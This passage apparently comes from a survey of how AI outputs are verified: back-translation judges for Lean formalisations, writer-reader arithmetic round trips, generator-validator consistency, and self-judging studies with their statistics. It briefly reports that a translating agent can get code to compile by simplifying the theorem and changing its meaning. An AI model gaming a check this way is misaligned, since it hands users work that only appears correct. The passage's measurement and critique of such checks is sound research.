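Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced the embeddings with a judging model in *FMC*. DeepSeek-R1 translates a competition problem into Lean, a proof assistant, and then translates the result back into English. The judging model compares the two English problems and must reject the formalisation if any condition or goal differs. In the school bus example, it would compare "a bus that has stopped" with "a bus that has stopped and is flashing its lights", so the omission would at least be visible.

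The published percentages for 58 formalisations are enough to reconstruct the rates. Of these, 32 were correct, so accuracy before the check was 55%.

| Judging model | $t$ | $f$ | $t/f$ | Accuracy after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.75 | 0.27 | 2.8 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.97 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 57% |

These models are old and the sample is small, but the differences are large. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted almost everything. Xie and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1 for their full collection of 4,798 problems, and 81.7% passed. This figure, which they call accuracy, is a pass rate from a judge that accepted half of the wrong formalisations in the smaller test.

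Comparing the formal version with the original can still miss some errors. In one of Xie and colleagues' geometry problems, about the angle bisectors of a triangle, the formal version gives three angles but never requires them to add up to 180 degrees, and it passed. The original problem doesn't state this requirement either, because the word "triangle" implies it. Xie and colleagues left geometry out of the final collection.

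A formal term can also differ in meaning from the English word. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) describes a theorem about a set of matrices that is closed under products and inverses. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so a set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the formal version, and the formal theorem is false. An English description of the formal version would still use the phrase "closed under inverses", as the original does.

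*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, a tool that checks formal specifications for Java programs. Monty describes a specification in English, and a model checks that every clause in the description matches one in the original assertion, and vice versa. This check catches some errors and misses others. For an operation that inserts an item into a list, one candidate specification wrongly excluded insertion at the end. Its description revealed the error, and it scored 0.525 out of 1. Another candidate failed when the inserted item was null (an empty value), but its description matched perfectly and it scored 1. Monty found that error by running the specification on test inputs. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full tool raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct from 75% to 91.6% on one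 set and from 64% to 85% on another.

### Trying until the check passes

Source-side checks are also less useful if the model keeps trying until something passes. Xie and colleagues sample each problem five times. If the model can produce only wrong versions of a problem, and DeepSeek-R1 independently accepts each one with 50% probability, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.5^5$, or 97%. On 57 problems, going from one sample to five raised the pass rate from 60% to 91%. Part of that increase comes from correct versions, because more attempts also give the model more chances to write one.

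*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) compared a back-translation judge with human experts on competition problems. The translator was Herald, a model trained to write Lean. *Herald* (2024) introduced both the translator and the judge, and warned that the judge would accept some wrong translations and reject some right ones.

| Attempts per problem | Judge accepts | Experts accept |
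|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |

The judge was slightly stricter than the experts with one attempt, but with 128 it accepted a translation of nearly every problem. The experts examined only the first of those attempts that Lean accepted as valid code, so the two figures in the bottom row don't describe the same translations. Some later attempts may have been correct. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that the judge hallucinates more when it has more translations to assess. But the same pattern would appear even if the judge's error rate never changed, because each problem has more chances to pass.

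Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with a purely formal check. They had a GPT-5.2 agent translate 227 university-level statements into Lean, with and without Lean's error messages. The messages raised the share of translations that compiled by 49.3 percentage points on average. Translations that also passed a faithfulness test, in which two models compared the translation with the original, accounted for 27.2 points of that gain. The other 22.1 points, nearly half, came from translations that compiled but were rejected for changing the meaning.

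In runs with error messages, 82.9% of the translations passed the faithfulness test when the agent finished in one or two steps, compared with 11.5% when it took 19 to 24. Hard statements need more steps, so the repairs may not have caused all of the decline. But an agent can get a translation to compile by simplifying the theorem.

Repair carries a different risk when the translations are already good, because it acts on every failed check, including false alarms. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, 79% of failed checks point to a real error if 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% do if 1% are wrong. Zhang and colleagues saw many false alarms when GPT-5.2 graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations that compiled, and a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real translation errors in only 4 of them. An automatic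 repair loop would also have tried to rewrite the other 50.

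## Word problems that show which step of the loop failed

When the loop failed on a traffic law, any of its three translations could have been at fault, and a judging model had to work out which. *The Communication Bottleneck* (Suau, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, locates the fault without a judge. It starts from arithmetic expressions that are correct by construction and gives each model's work to sixteen readers.

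### The experiment

Each round trip has four steps:

1. A program generates an expression, such as $(E - H) - H$.
2. One model, the writer, turns it into a short word problem. In this case, a farmer with E acres plants H acres of corn and another H of soybeans, and the question is how many acres remain.
3. A second model, the reader, sees only the word problem and writes down the expression it describes. Here it wrote $E - (H + H)$.
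4. Algebra software subtracts one expression from the other and simplifies. A result of zero means that they match, as they do here.

If the writer could put "E + H" in the story, the reader would only have to copy it, which is leakage. A rule-based guard therefore rejects any word problem with a plus, multiplication or division sign next to a letter or number. It allows minus signs because the same character serves as a hyphen. It also rejects problems that omit a variable or repeat themselves endlessly. Every rejection counts as a failed round trip. Problems from the large commercial models almost never broke the rule against symbols, but 80% of those from the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, did.

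The 2,450 expressions contain two to eight operations, nested two to six levels deep. Only 105 have four operations or fewer, so most are much more complicated than a school problem. Twelve of the sixteen models are open-weight, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the other four are GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Every model wrote problems and read the problems from all sixteen, giving 256 writer-reader pairs. The table shows the percentage of expressions recovered for 36 of these pairs.

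| Reader | Gemma 3 27B writes | Phi-4 writes | Haiku 4.5 writes | Gemini 3 Flash writes | GPT-5 writes | Gemini 3.1 Pro writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.3 | 29.8 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 56.3 | 64.8 |
| Phi-4 | 4.5 | 32.8 | 58.3 | 52.3 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4.6 | 33.0 | 59.6 | 56.3 | 79.1 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.4 | 34.2 | 62.5 | 60.6 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 34.7 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 91.3 | 88.5 |
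| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4 | 35.5 | 62.9 | 62.4 | 92.9 | 88.7 |

Gemma 3 27B recovered 64.8% of the expressions from word problems written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini recovered only 4.4% from Gemma's. Gemma is fairly good at recovering expressions but very bad at writing the problems, and even a strong model can't recover information that a problem leaves out.

### Blaming the writer or the reader

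For a word problem $w$, the share of readers who recover a particular expression $e'$ is

$$P(e' \mid w) = \frac{\text{number of readers who recover } e' \text{ from } w}{16}$$

If at least one reader recovers the original expression, the word problem must have contained enough information, so the rule attributes the error to the readers who failed. If none does, it attributes the error to the writer. For example, GPT-5 wrote a problem about counting saplings in which the reader must subtract the result of "taking 9 away from 1". Qwen3-14B wrote 9 − 1 instead of 1 − 9. Another reader recovered the correct expression, so the error is attributed to Qwen3-14B.

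When no reader succeeds, their wrong answers can show what is wrong with the problem. If 14 of the 16 return the same wrong expression, the problem is probably clear but describes a different calculation. Suau and colleagues report that this was typical of the weakest writers. If the answers vary widely, the problem is garbled or ambiguous. Phi-4, for instance, described $G \times (D + C) / H$ as a piece of music with G measures, each containing D beats "plus an additional {C} beats", which could belong to every measure or to the whole piece.

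If all the readers give the same answer, their agreement establishes only what the word problem means. Comparing that answer with the original expression shows whether the writer turned the expression into words correctly.

This rule attributes 73.6% of the failures to the writer. Suau and colleagues call this a lower estimate because one successful reader is enough to clear the writer. Adding readers can lower the writer's share but not raise it. The rule is lenient with ambiguous problems. The best single reader recovered 64.5% of the expressions from Gemini 3 Flash's problems, but the published counts imply that at least one reader recovered about 81%. The 73.6% also excludes problems that the guard rejected. Counting those as the writer's failures would raise the share to 79%.

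The estimate would be too high if all sixteen readers often failed on a clear problem. Suau and colleagues calculate that this should have happened less than once if the readers' errors were independent, and acknowledge that this assumption is optimistic. In two of their examples, readers used letters that aren't in the text. In one, someone plants F flower bulbs, 8 more flowers bloom, and someone adds E extra flowers, but the readers returned D + 8 + E. In the other, several readers used the letter C. Suau and colleagues attribute these failures to the wording, but both problems look clear, and a fault in how the experiment passed problems to the readers could also explain the stray letters.

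The writers' share of failures also depends heavily on the models. The writer accounted for 99.9% of the failures on Qwen3-0.6B's problems, but only 3.1% on GPT-5's. With only the four commercial models as readers, the writers' share rises to 91.1%. Suau and colleagues attribute this to having fewer readers who could clear a writer by recovering the problem, but the counts suggest that the main cause is the removal of many failures by weak readers on clear problems. Dropping the twelve open models adds only about 1,000 problems that nobody recovered to the original 18,038.

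### False alarms when one model does both jobs

Someone could use this loop to check an expression, just as earlier loops checked a program or a legal formula by describing and rebuilding it. Every expression in the study is correct, so every failure would be a false alarm. When the same model did both the writing and the reading, the false alarm rate was 8.7% for GPT-5 and 39.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

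Some of those failures were justified if the purpose is instead to check the word problem, for example before giving it to pupils. Readers can use the counts to roughly separate these failures from the rest. The third column includes problems that the guard rejected.

| Model in both roles | Failed | No reader recovered it | Another reader recovered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.7% | 1.6% | 7.1% |
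| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.4% | 19.3% | 20.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.4% | 23.7% | 16.7% |

In most of GPT-5's failures, therefore, the word problem was sound too, and the rejection was a false alarm. In one, GPT-5 wrote a sound problem about glazing trays of cookies, then left out a multiplication sign when it read the problem back, and the software couldn't interpret the result. Asking a second reader before rejecting anything would remove many such alarms. But, like repeated attempts at a formalisation, it would also let more wrong answers pass. How many can't be measured here, because the experiment contains no wrong expressions and so gives $t$ (0.913 for GPT-5 and 0.606 for Gemini 3 Flash) but not $f$.

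Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*, ran an earlier loop of this kind, with logical formulas and one model in both roles. They also worked out how often a bad description might pass because two mistakes cancel. If $p_W$ is the chance of describing a formula correctly, $p_R$ the chance of reading a description correctly, and $p_H$ the chance that a misreading happens to restore the original, then

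$$P(\text{bad description passes}) = (1 - p_W)(1 - p_R)\,p_H$$

With both accuracies at 80% and $p_H$ at 10%, the formula gives 0.4%, but it multiplies the chances of the two mistakes as if they were unrelated. In one of Karia and colleagues' examples, a model had to describe a logical formula meaning that neither of two statements is true, and wrote that they are not both true. A correct reading of that sentence gives a different logical formula, so the loop fails, as it should. But a model that writes "not both" when it means "neither" may make the same mistake when reading it.

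### Pairing different models

If models relied on private habits of this sort, they should be the best readers of their own writing. None of the sixteen was. The best pair overall was GPT-5 writing and Gemini 3.1 Pro reading, at 92.9%, compared with 88.5% when they swapped roles. It beat GPT-5 on its own by 1.6 points, or about 39 expressions. The results by nesting depth are less tidy:

| Writer and reader | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 | All |
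|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, then Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 90.3 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5 alone | 95.2 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 98.1 | 96.1 | 96.3 | 68.0 | 88.7 |

Gemini alone did better than the mixed pair at depths 4 and 5, and GPT-5 alone did slightly better at depth 6. The mixed pair did best overall because it avoided Gemini's sudden weakness in writing about the deepest expressions. So the result supports choosing a good writer and a good reader separately, but it doesn't show that using two models helps in itself.

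The stronger reason for using a second model is that it may catch wrong answers the first would accept. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models judge solutions directly and found that checking by a model from another family improved results more than self-checking. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. After adjusting for each model's general leniency, they found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the question again didn't help much, since the model made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time.

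A second model also produces somewhat different findings. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. That is still a lot of overlap, which is consistent with the earlier evidence on correlated errors.

### Longer and more deeply nested expressions

Recovery falls as expressions grow. It dropped from 88% with three operations to 71% with eight for the commercial writers, and from 64% with two operations to 13% with eight for open-weight writers with at least 8 billion parameters. The most common error, in 72% of cases, was recovering the wrong number of operations. Karia and colleagues saw the same decline with logical formulas, where no model recovered more than half of those with over 20 operators.

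The shape of the expression also matters. $((A + B) \times C) - D$ is easy to tell as a story because each step acts on the previous result. In $A - (B \times (C + D))$, the story has to introduce A, set it aside, work out the rest and then come back to it. Suau and colleagues counted the operations whose right-hand side contains another operation. Among expressions of the same depth, this count had an average correlation of −0.48 with accuracy. Accuracy on shapes with four operations and four levels ranged from 30.6% to 52.7%, but there were only about five expressions per shape, so some of that spread is probably chance.

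Of the four operations, division caused the most trouble and addition the least. The order of the numbers matters in division and subtraction, so the story has to make clear which number is divided by the other or subtracted from it.

A loop therefore raises false alarms more often on complicated answers. If long and short wrong expressions fail the check about equally often, a failed check is weaker evidence of an error in a long expression than in a short one.

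### What a perfect writer would change

To measure how much the English lowers recovery, Suau and colleagues replaced the writer with software that converts each expression into an unambiguous format. They tried JSON, a common way of storing nested data, and a nested list that puts each operation before its inputs. Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters recovered 85% to 88% of the expressions from the better format and 65% to 70% from the best writer's word problems. The English accounts for this gap of 18 to 20 points, which grew with the number of operations. The reader alone was responsible for the 12% to 15% of expressions not recovered from the better format, so even a perfect writer wouldn't eliminate false alarms.

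Switching a verification loop to JSON for this reason would be a mistake, because wrong expressions would then pass as easily as right ones, as they would in a flawless version of the legal loop. English is useful in a loop because a person or a model can compare it with what the user wanted.

The other way to reduce the loss is to train the writer. Suau and colleagues trained ten open models on about 3,600 examples covering both directions. The examples used the same operations as the test and similar shapes, but different letters and numbers. With Qwen3-32B in both roles, recovery rose from 26.5% to 85.6%. Averaged over ten untrained readers, the trained writers scored 52% to 60%. Suau and colleagues compare this with 45.1% for an untrained Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini's score includes the deepest expressions, which the trained models' scores leave out. On the 1,790 expressions used to score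 the trained models, Gemini's result works out to about 50%, so the trained models still lead, though the weakest does so only narrowly.

Suau and colleagues describe these gains as an upper limit because the training closely resembled the test. They also trained the models on invented assembly instructions, such as riveting a bronze ball to a copper coin, with no arithmetic. Nine of the ten improved at writing problems, but the best reached only 32.7%. The training also changed the models' style. Phi-4's version of the music problem became a list of steps: first add D and C, then multiply by G, then divide by H. This version is easy to recover and passes the guard, but it is hardly a word problem any more because it just spells out the expression in words.

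### Reasoning and realistic expressions

Suau and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in all the models to measure reading and writing separately from problem-solving. A model that can check its work before answering would probably raise fewer false alarms. Karia and colleagues tested two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, on about 400 expressions, and neither reliably preserved the meaning.

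The results also vary by subject. When Suau and colleagues repeated the experiment with logical formulas and fourteen of the models, GPT-5's own loop failed 19.6% of the time, more than twice as often as with arithmetic. Phi-4 fell from third-best reader to last. The method works only where software can decide whether two answers are equivalent, which excludes tasks such as planning, where many answers can be right.

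The expressions are artificial, and few real stories involve taking 9 away from 1. Real calculations follow familiar patterns, which should make them easier to describe and to recover, so the false alarm rates here may be higher than those in everyday use. But familiarity could lead a reader to correct a writer's mistake, as back-translators sometimes do, and the loop would then pass a faulty word problem.

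## A model judging content it has just made

A model can also check its own work without rebuilding anything, by judging whether its output has the property requested in the prompt. Early chatbots often failed at this, although it sounds easier than a full loop. In September 2023, ChatGPT gave 15 as the answer to 7 + 8, then replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce generator-validator consistency, which measures how often a model's verdict on its own answer matches what it was prompted to write.

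If a test only counted how often a model approves its own answers, a model that approves everything would score 100%. Li and colleagues prevented this in two ways. For some tasks, they asked at random for a right or a wrong answer, so the matching verdict was sometimes "true" and sometimes "false". For others, the model had to pick the better of two texts, which appeared in random order. GPT-4's judgments matched what it had generated 75.8% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 95% on trivia questions, but only 76% on sums and 62% on a number puzzle.

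In one version of that puzzle, the model has to change one number in 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 so that the result is 52. Changing the 4 to 1 works. Suppose the model instead offers 4 × 7 + 3 × 11, which makes 61, and then correctly judges this to be wrong. Its consistency score would be the same as for ChatGPT's sum, where the model rejected a correct answer.

Some disagreement between writing and judging isn't a fault at all. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both correctly answer the same question, but a model will nearly always write the common term. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, therefore argue that a model's verdicts shouldn't simply follow how likely it is to write each answer. For an idealised consistent agent, they derive approximately

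$$\frac{p_V(y)}{1 - p_V(y)} \approx \frac{p_G(y)}{p_{G'}(y)}$$

where $p_V(y)$ is the probability that the agent judges $y$ valid, $p_G(y)$ is the probability that it writes $y$ when the prompt wants a right answer, and $p_{G'}(y)$ is the same for a prompt that wants a wrong one. Suppose a model writes "heart attack" 60% of the time for the first prompt and 0.6% for the second, and "myocardial infarction" 2% and 0.02% of the time. Both ratios are 100, so it should accept both terms equally readily. Rodriguez and colleagues use this relationship to train models, and the next section covers training of that general kind.

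### The Potemkin test

GPT-4o can explain the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, produce words that don't fit it, and then recognise that they don't rhyme. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) call this pattern "potemkin understanding", after the legend of Potemkin's fake villages. The seven models they tested defined 32 concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but even when the definition was right, the models failed about 40% of the tasks that required writing or editing an example.

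To test whether the models were consistently mistaken or contradicted themselves, Mancoridis and colleagues had each model write either an example or a non-example of a concept, then judge in a separate prompt whether it was an example. The score is the share of mismatches, doubled so that 0 means full agreement and 1 is the result expected from guessing. Nine models scored between 0.03 (o3-mini) and 0.64 (GPT-4o), so GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its own output about a third of the time.

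They also built an automated test that needs an answer key only for its starting question:

1. The model answers a benchmark question, and the test continues only if the answer is right.
2. The model writes five new questions about the same concept.
3. It answers them correctly, and on request also writes slightly wrong answers.
4. In a new prompt, it grades each answer.

Every grade that differs from the intended one counts as a failure. The deliberately wrong answers stop a lenient grader from getting a perfect score. The average was 0.62 on the same doubled scale, so about 31% of the grades differed from the intended ones.

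Mancoridis and colleagues call this figure a lower bound on misunderstanding. If the model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, and both count as misunderstandings. If it approves a wrong answer, the answer and the grade share an error, which no test that compares a model only with itself can count.

Their own example shows that a mismatch is weak evidence about whether the answer is correct. The model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, one on the father's side and the other on the mother's, and answered that they are third cousins. It then rejected this answer, which was correct because great-grandchildren of brothers are third cousins.

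Consistency in one task also doesn't carry over to another. o3-mini scored 0.03 on judging its own examples but 0.66 on the automated test, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61 and 0.36. Across the nine models, the two published scores have a correlation of about −0.5. Nine models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the results make it hard to treat consistency as a single property of a model.

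### Twelve tests for each concept

Mancoridis and Hitzig responded to this variety by combining twelve tests. They ran them on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using questions from five benchmarks in general reasoning, medicine, finance and professional work. The model first names the concept behind a question in at most three words, such as "opportunity cost". It then writes something that depends on the concept and, in a new prompt, judges or solves what it wrote. The tests produced 3,951 results on 491 concepts.

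The tests fall into three groups. In the first, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question and then solves it. In the second, it answers a question with good, bad or incomplete reasons and then judges those reasons. In the third, it writes examples or properties of a concept and then judges them.

A model that guesses will agree with itself more often on a yes-or-no test than on a question with five options. To make the tests comparable, Mancoridis and Hitzig adjust the share of agreement $\hat{C}$ for the share $p_{ch}$ that guessing would produce:

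$$\hat{C}^{adj} = \frac{\hat{C} - p_{ch}}{1 - p_{ch}}$$

The result is 0 for guessing, 1 for full agreement, and negative if the model disagrees with itself more often than a guesser would. The table gives the averages for the medical concepts in the clinical analysis. The percentages follow from the adjusted scores.

| Family | What the model has to write | Agreement | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
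| Rewriting | A question where no original option is right | 58% | 0.47 |
| Rewriting | A question where the preceding option is right | 71% | 0.61 |
| Reasons | Right answer, right reasons | 89% | 0.78 |
| Reasons | Right answer, wrong reasons | 86% | 0.72 |
| Reasons | Wrong answer, wrong reasons | 85% | 0.70 |
| Reasons | Right answer, incomplete reasons | 44% | −0.11 |
| Concepts | A valid example | 97% | 0.94 |
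| Concepts | An invalid example | 86% | 0.71 |
| Concepts | An example with true attributes | 86% | 0.71 |
| Concepts | An example with a false attribute | 96% | 0.91 |
| Concepts | A list of true examples | 86% | 0.71 |
| Concepts | A list of reliable properties | 89% | 0.78 |

Models differed a lot. In the full suite, GPT-4o scored between 0.84 and 1.00 on the first three tests about reasons, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.16 and 0.74. Repeating the same test five times usually gave the same result, so sampling randomness doesn't explain most of the variation.

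### Failing to choose "none of the above"

The test in the first row of the table is the closest to a loop, because the model has to solve the question it wrote instead of only giving a verdict. The example in the instructions is 3 + 5, with the options 8, 9, 10 and 11. The model might change the sum to 3 + 15, which makes every option wrong, and add a fifth option, "none of the above". The model passes if it chooses that option in a new prompt.

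Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 77% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 30%, although both had answered the original multiple-choice questions correctly. Mancoridis and Hitzig take such failures as a sign that a model doesn't preserve a change it made itself. Judging by the standard errors, each percentage is based on only about a dozen questions, so both are uncertain.

A model can also fail because it rewrote the question badly. If it changes 3 + 5 to 4 + 5, one of the old options, 9, becomes right. If it later chooses 9, it has solved the question correctly but still fails. Mancoridis and Hitzig had GPT-5 Pro audit 200 outputs, but told it to check only whether the output followed the format, not whether the rewritten question worked. So we can't tell how many of GPT-5.2's failures came from bad rewrites and how many came from bad solutions.

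A model can also pass the check when its answer is wrong. For example, the original question might ask for the capital of New Zealand and offer Wellington, Canberra, Suva and Apia. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia could change "New Zealand" to "Australia", conclude that no option fits, and later choose "none of the above". It passes because it used the same false belief both times, even though the correct answer, Canberra, was on the list.

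### Consistent models and clinical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig used a collection of known medical mistakes to see whether consistency goes with reliability. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) describes how the mistakes were collected. One model played a patient and another a doctor, and two judging models looked for mistakes in the conversation. Each mistake became a short scenario that could be given to other models, and medical experts validated the mistakes.

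In one scenario, a patient with heart disease mentions chest tightness and asks whether it might be anxiety. The model called the symptoms very consistent with anxiety and advised emergency care only if certain warning signs appeared. The physicians counted this as a mistake because the patient's heart disease already made the chest tightness urgent.

For each model and each of 49 medical concepts, Mancoridis and Hitzig calculated the share of related mistakes that the model reproduced. They then fitted an equation for the expected share, $\mu$:

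$$\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{accuracy} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{consistency}$$

Accuracy is the model's score on ordinary medical exam questions about the concept, and consistency is its average adjusted score on the twelve tests. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps $\mu$ between 0 and 1. More accurate models reproduced fewer mistakes, as expected, but more consistent models reproduced more of them, with $\beta_2 = 1.116$ (p = 0.036, allowing for correlation between results from the same model or the same concept). Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the consistency dilemma.

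The coefficient means that a rise of 0.2 in consistency, about one standard deviation, goes with 25% higher odds of reproducing a mistake. A model that reproduced half of the mistakes would then reproduce about 56%.

The relationship holds only between models. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared concepts within the same model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66). If a model is consistent about seizures but not about asthma, that doesn't predict which it will get wrong more often. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs that prediction more than a comparison of models.

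The comparison within models is a weak test, though. The published spreads imply that each test ran only once for each model and concept, so each consistency score is an average of twelve single results. Chance alone could give the scores a standard deviation of about 0.19, and the observed one was 0.21. Scores this noisy could hide a real relationship in either direction.

### Why consistent models might make more mistakes

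There is nothing paradoxical about a consistent model being a poor checker. If a model judges its own ordinary answers, its consistency is the share of all answers that pass:

$$C = p \cdot t + (1 - p) \cdot f$$

with prior accuracy $p$, true agreement rate $t$ and false agreement rate $f$ as before. Approving more wrong answers raises $C$ just as approving more right ones does. Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time. One has $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, so $C$ is 0.76, and 95% of the answers it approves are right. The other has $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.9$. Its $C$ is 0.94, but only 81% of the answers it approves are right.

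A tendency to say yes would produce this pattern, and the suite can't rule it out. In all ten tests with a verdict, "yes" is the answer that counts as agreement. Even for an invalid example, the model is asked whether the text is an invalid example. A model that said yes to everything would score 1, and the correction for guessing wouldn't help, because it assumes that a model with no understanding says yes half the time. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't separated this tendency from consistency. Both earlier tests guarded against this tendency.

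In five of the ten tests, however, a yes means that something is wrong with the content. The average adjusted score for these tests is 0.59, or 0.76 without the test on incomplete reasons. It is 0.78 for the other five, where a yes means that the content is good. Apart from the test on incomplete reasons, the models recognised their deliberate faults almost as often as their good content, so the averages don't suggest a general tendency to approve their own work.

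Not all models lean towards yes. Braun (2025) gave five older models about 38,000 variations of questions about legal texts in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*. In English, replacing a neutral choice ("valid" or "void") with a yes-or-no question increased the answers on the "no" side by 31% to 203%. Four of the five models also leaned towards "no" when asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then means the opposite. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern. If this tendency varies between models, it could help explain a relationship that appears only when models are compared with each other.

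The result depends most on the test on incomplete reasons. Without it, the coefficient falls from 1.116 to 0.617 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.236). Mancoridis and Hitzig point out that many clinical mistakes are also omissions, such as a missing safety warning, but this doesn't explain the direction of the relationship. A model scores as consistent on this test if it notices that its reasons are incomplete, so one would expect it to leave out fewer warnings.

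The test may partly measure how often a model gives sufficient reasons when the prompt tells it not to. As an example of incomplete reasoning, its instructions give the argument that 11 is the prime number among 9, 10, 11 and 12 because it is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. That reasoning is complete, since every number from 2 to 24 that isn't divisible by 2 or 3 is prime. A model that judged it complete would be right but would be scored as inconsistent. If strong models tend to give sufficient reasons despite the prompt, they would score low on this test and also make fewer clinical mistakes. Nobody has tested whether they do, but this tendency would produce the observed relationship without any dilemma.

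The small number of models is another problem. The suite covers ten, but the clinical analysis dropped Gemini 3 Pro after its maker withdrew access, and its 440 pairs of model and concept are consistent with nine models. The p-value of 0.036 relies on an approximation designed for many groups. With a standard adjustment for nine groups, it would be about 0.07. Even without that adjustment, leaving out any one of four tests raises the p-value above 0.05.

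The models also differ in ways the analysis can't fully account for. GPT-4o is the oldest of them and one of the most consistent, and an older model may make more clinical mistakes. Adjusting for accuracy on medical exams should correct for this, but accuracy averaged 90%, which leaves little room to distinguish the models. The choice of scenarios may also make Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 look worse than the rest, because the scenarios' developers first tried each one on these two models and seem to have kept those that reproduced the mistake.

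So the study gives good reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone, but it doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it less safe.

### Confirming an old fact and a new one

Judging a fact differs from judging an example of a concept, because the model may recognise an answer it can't produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call this the factual generation-verification gap. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and when training moved on to other subjects, they kept the ability to confirm it longer than the ability to state it.

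They then changed the answers in the training texts, for example by replacing Hoibalbali with another drug as the cure. The models soon gave only the new answer when asked for the cure, but they could confirm both drugs when asked to verify one. The training texts had never stated that the old answer was now wrong, and real updates rarely do either. For example, a report that a company has a new chief executive often doesn't mention that articles naming the previous one are out of date.

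This is a problem for any single-question check. A model that names the new chief executive and then confirms the name passes, but it might have confirmed the previous chief executive's name just as readily. Asking about both names would reveal the problem without an answer key, because two people can't both hold the job. Gorbett and colleagues used the same principle when they asked models to judge a claim and its opposite.

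Davidson and colleagues found a weaker form of the problem in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. They asked the models whether a song had held a certain position in the US singles chart in a certain week, and sometimes substituted the song that held that position in a nearby week. The odds that the models rejected these songs were about 40% lower than for random songs from the top ten, and the effect was strongest for songs from one week earlier or later.

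They also measured how often the models accepted true and false statements about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. These rates correspond to $t$ and $f$, except that researchers wrote the statements instead of the models. "Low" and "medium" refer to how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Model | True accepted | False accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 0.82 | 0.17 | 4.8 |
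| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 0.89 | 0.25 | 3.6 |
| GPT 5.4, low | 0.82 | 0.36 | 2.3 |
| GPT 5.4, medium | 0.90 | 0.39 | 2.3 |
| GPT 5.4 mini, low | 0.71 | 0.46 | 1.5 |
| GPT 5.4 mini, medium | 0.91 | 0.57 | 1.6 |

More reasoning made GPT 5.4 mini accept far more true statements but also more false ones, so its approval became hardly more informative. A test that measured only the acceptance of true statements would have ranked it as the best checker in the table. Current models clearly differ in their tendency to say yes, since Gemini 3.1 Pro shows almost none.

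Verification can still help a lot. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of false ones. If it rejected its own wrong scores equally often, an answer that passed the check would have an 87% chance of being right, up from 50%.

### Why a model's own errors are harder to reject

That condition probably doesn't hold, because Davidson and colleagues made the false scores by randomly changing the real ones, and a model's own mistakes are likely to seem more plausible to it. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model given wrong answers from elsewhere corrected 99% of those that answered a different question, 93% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 75% of those that GPT-4o had written to be plausible. An answer the model itself chose as most likely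 should resemble the last group.

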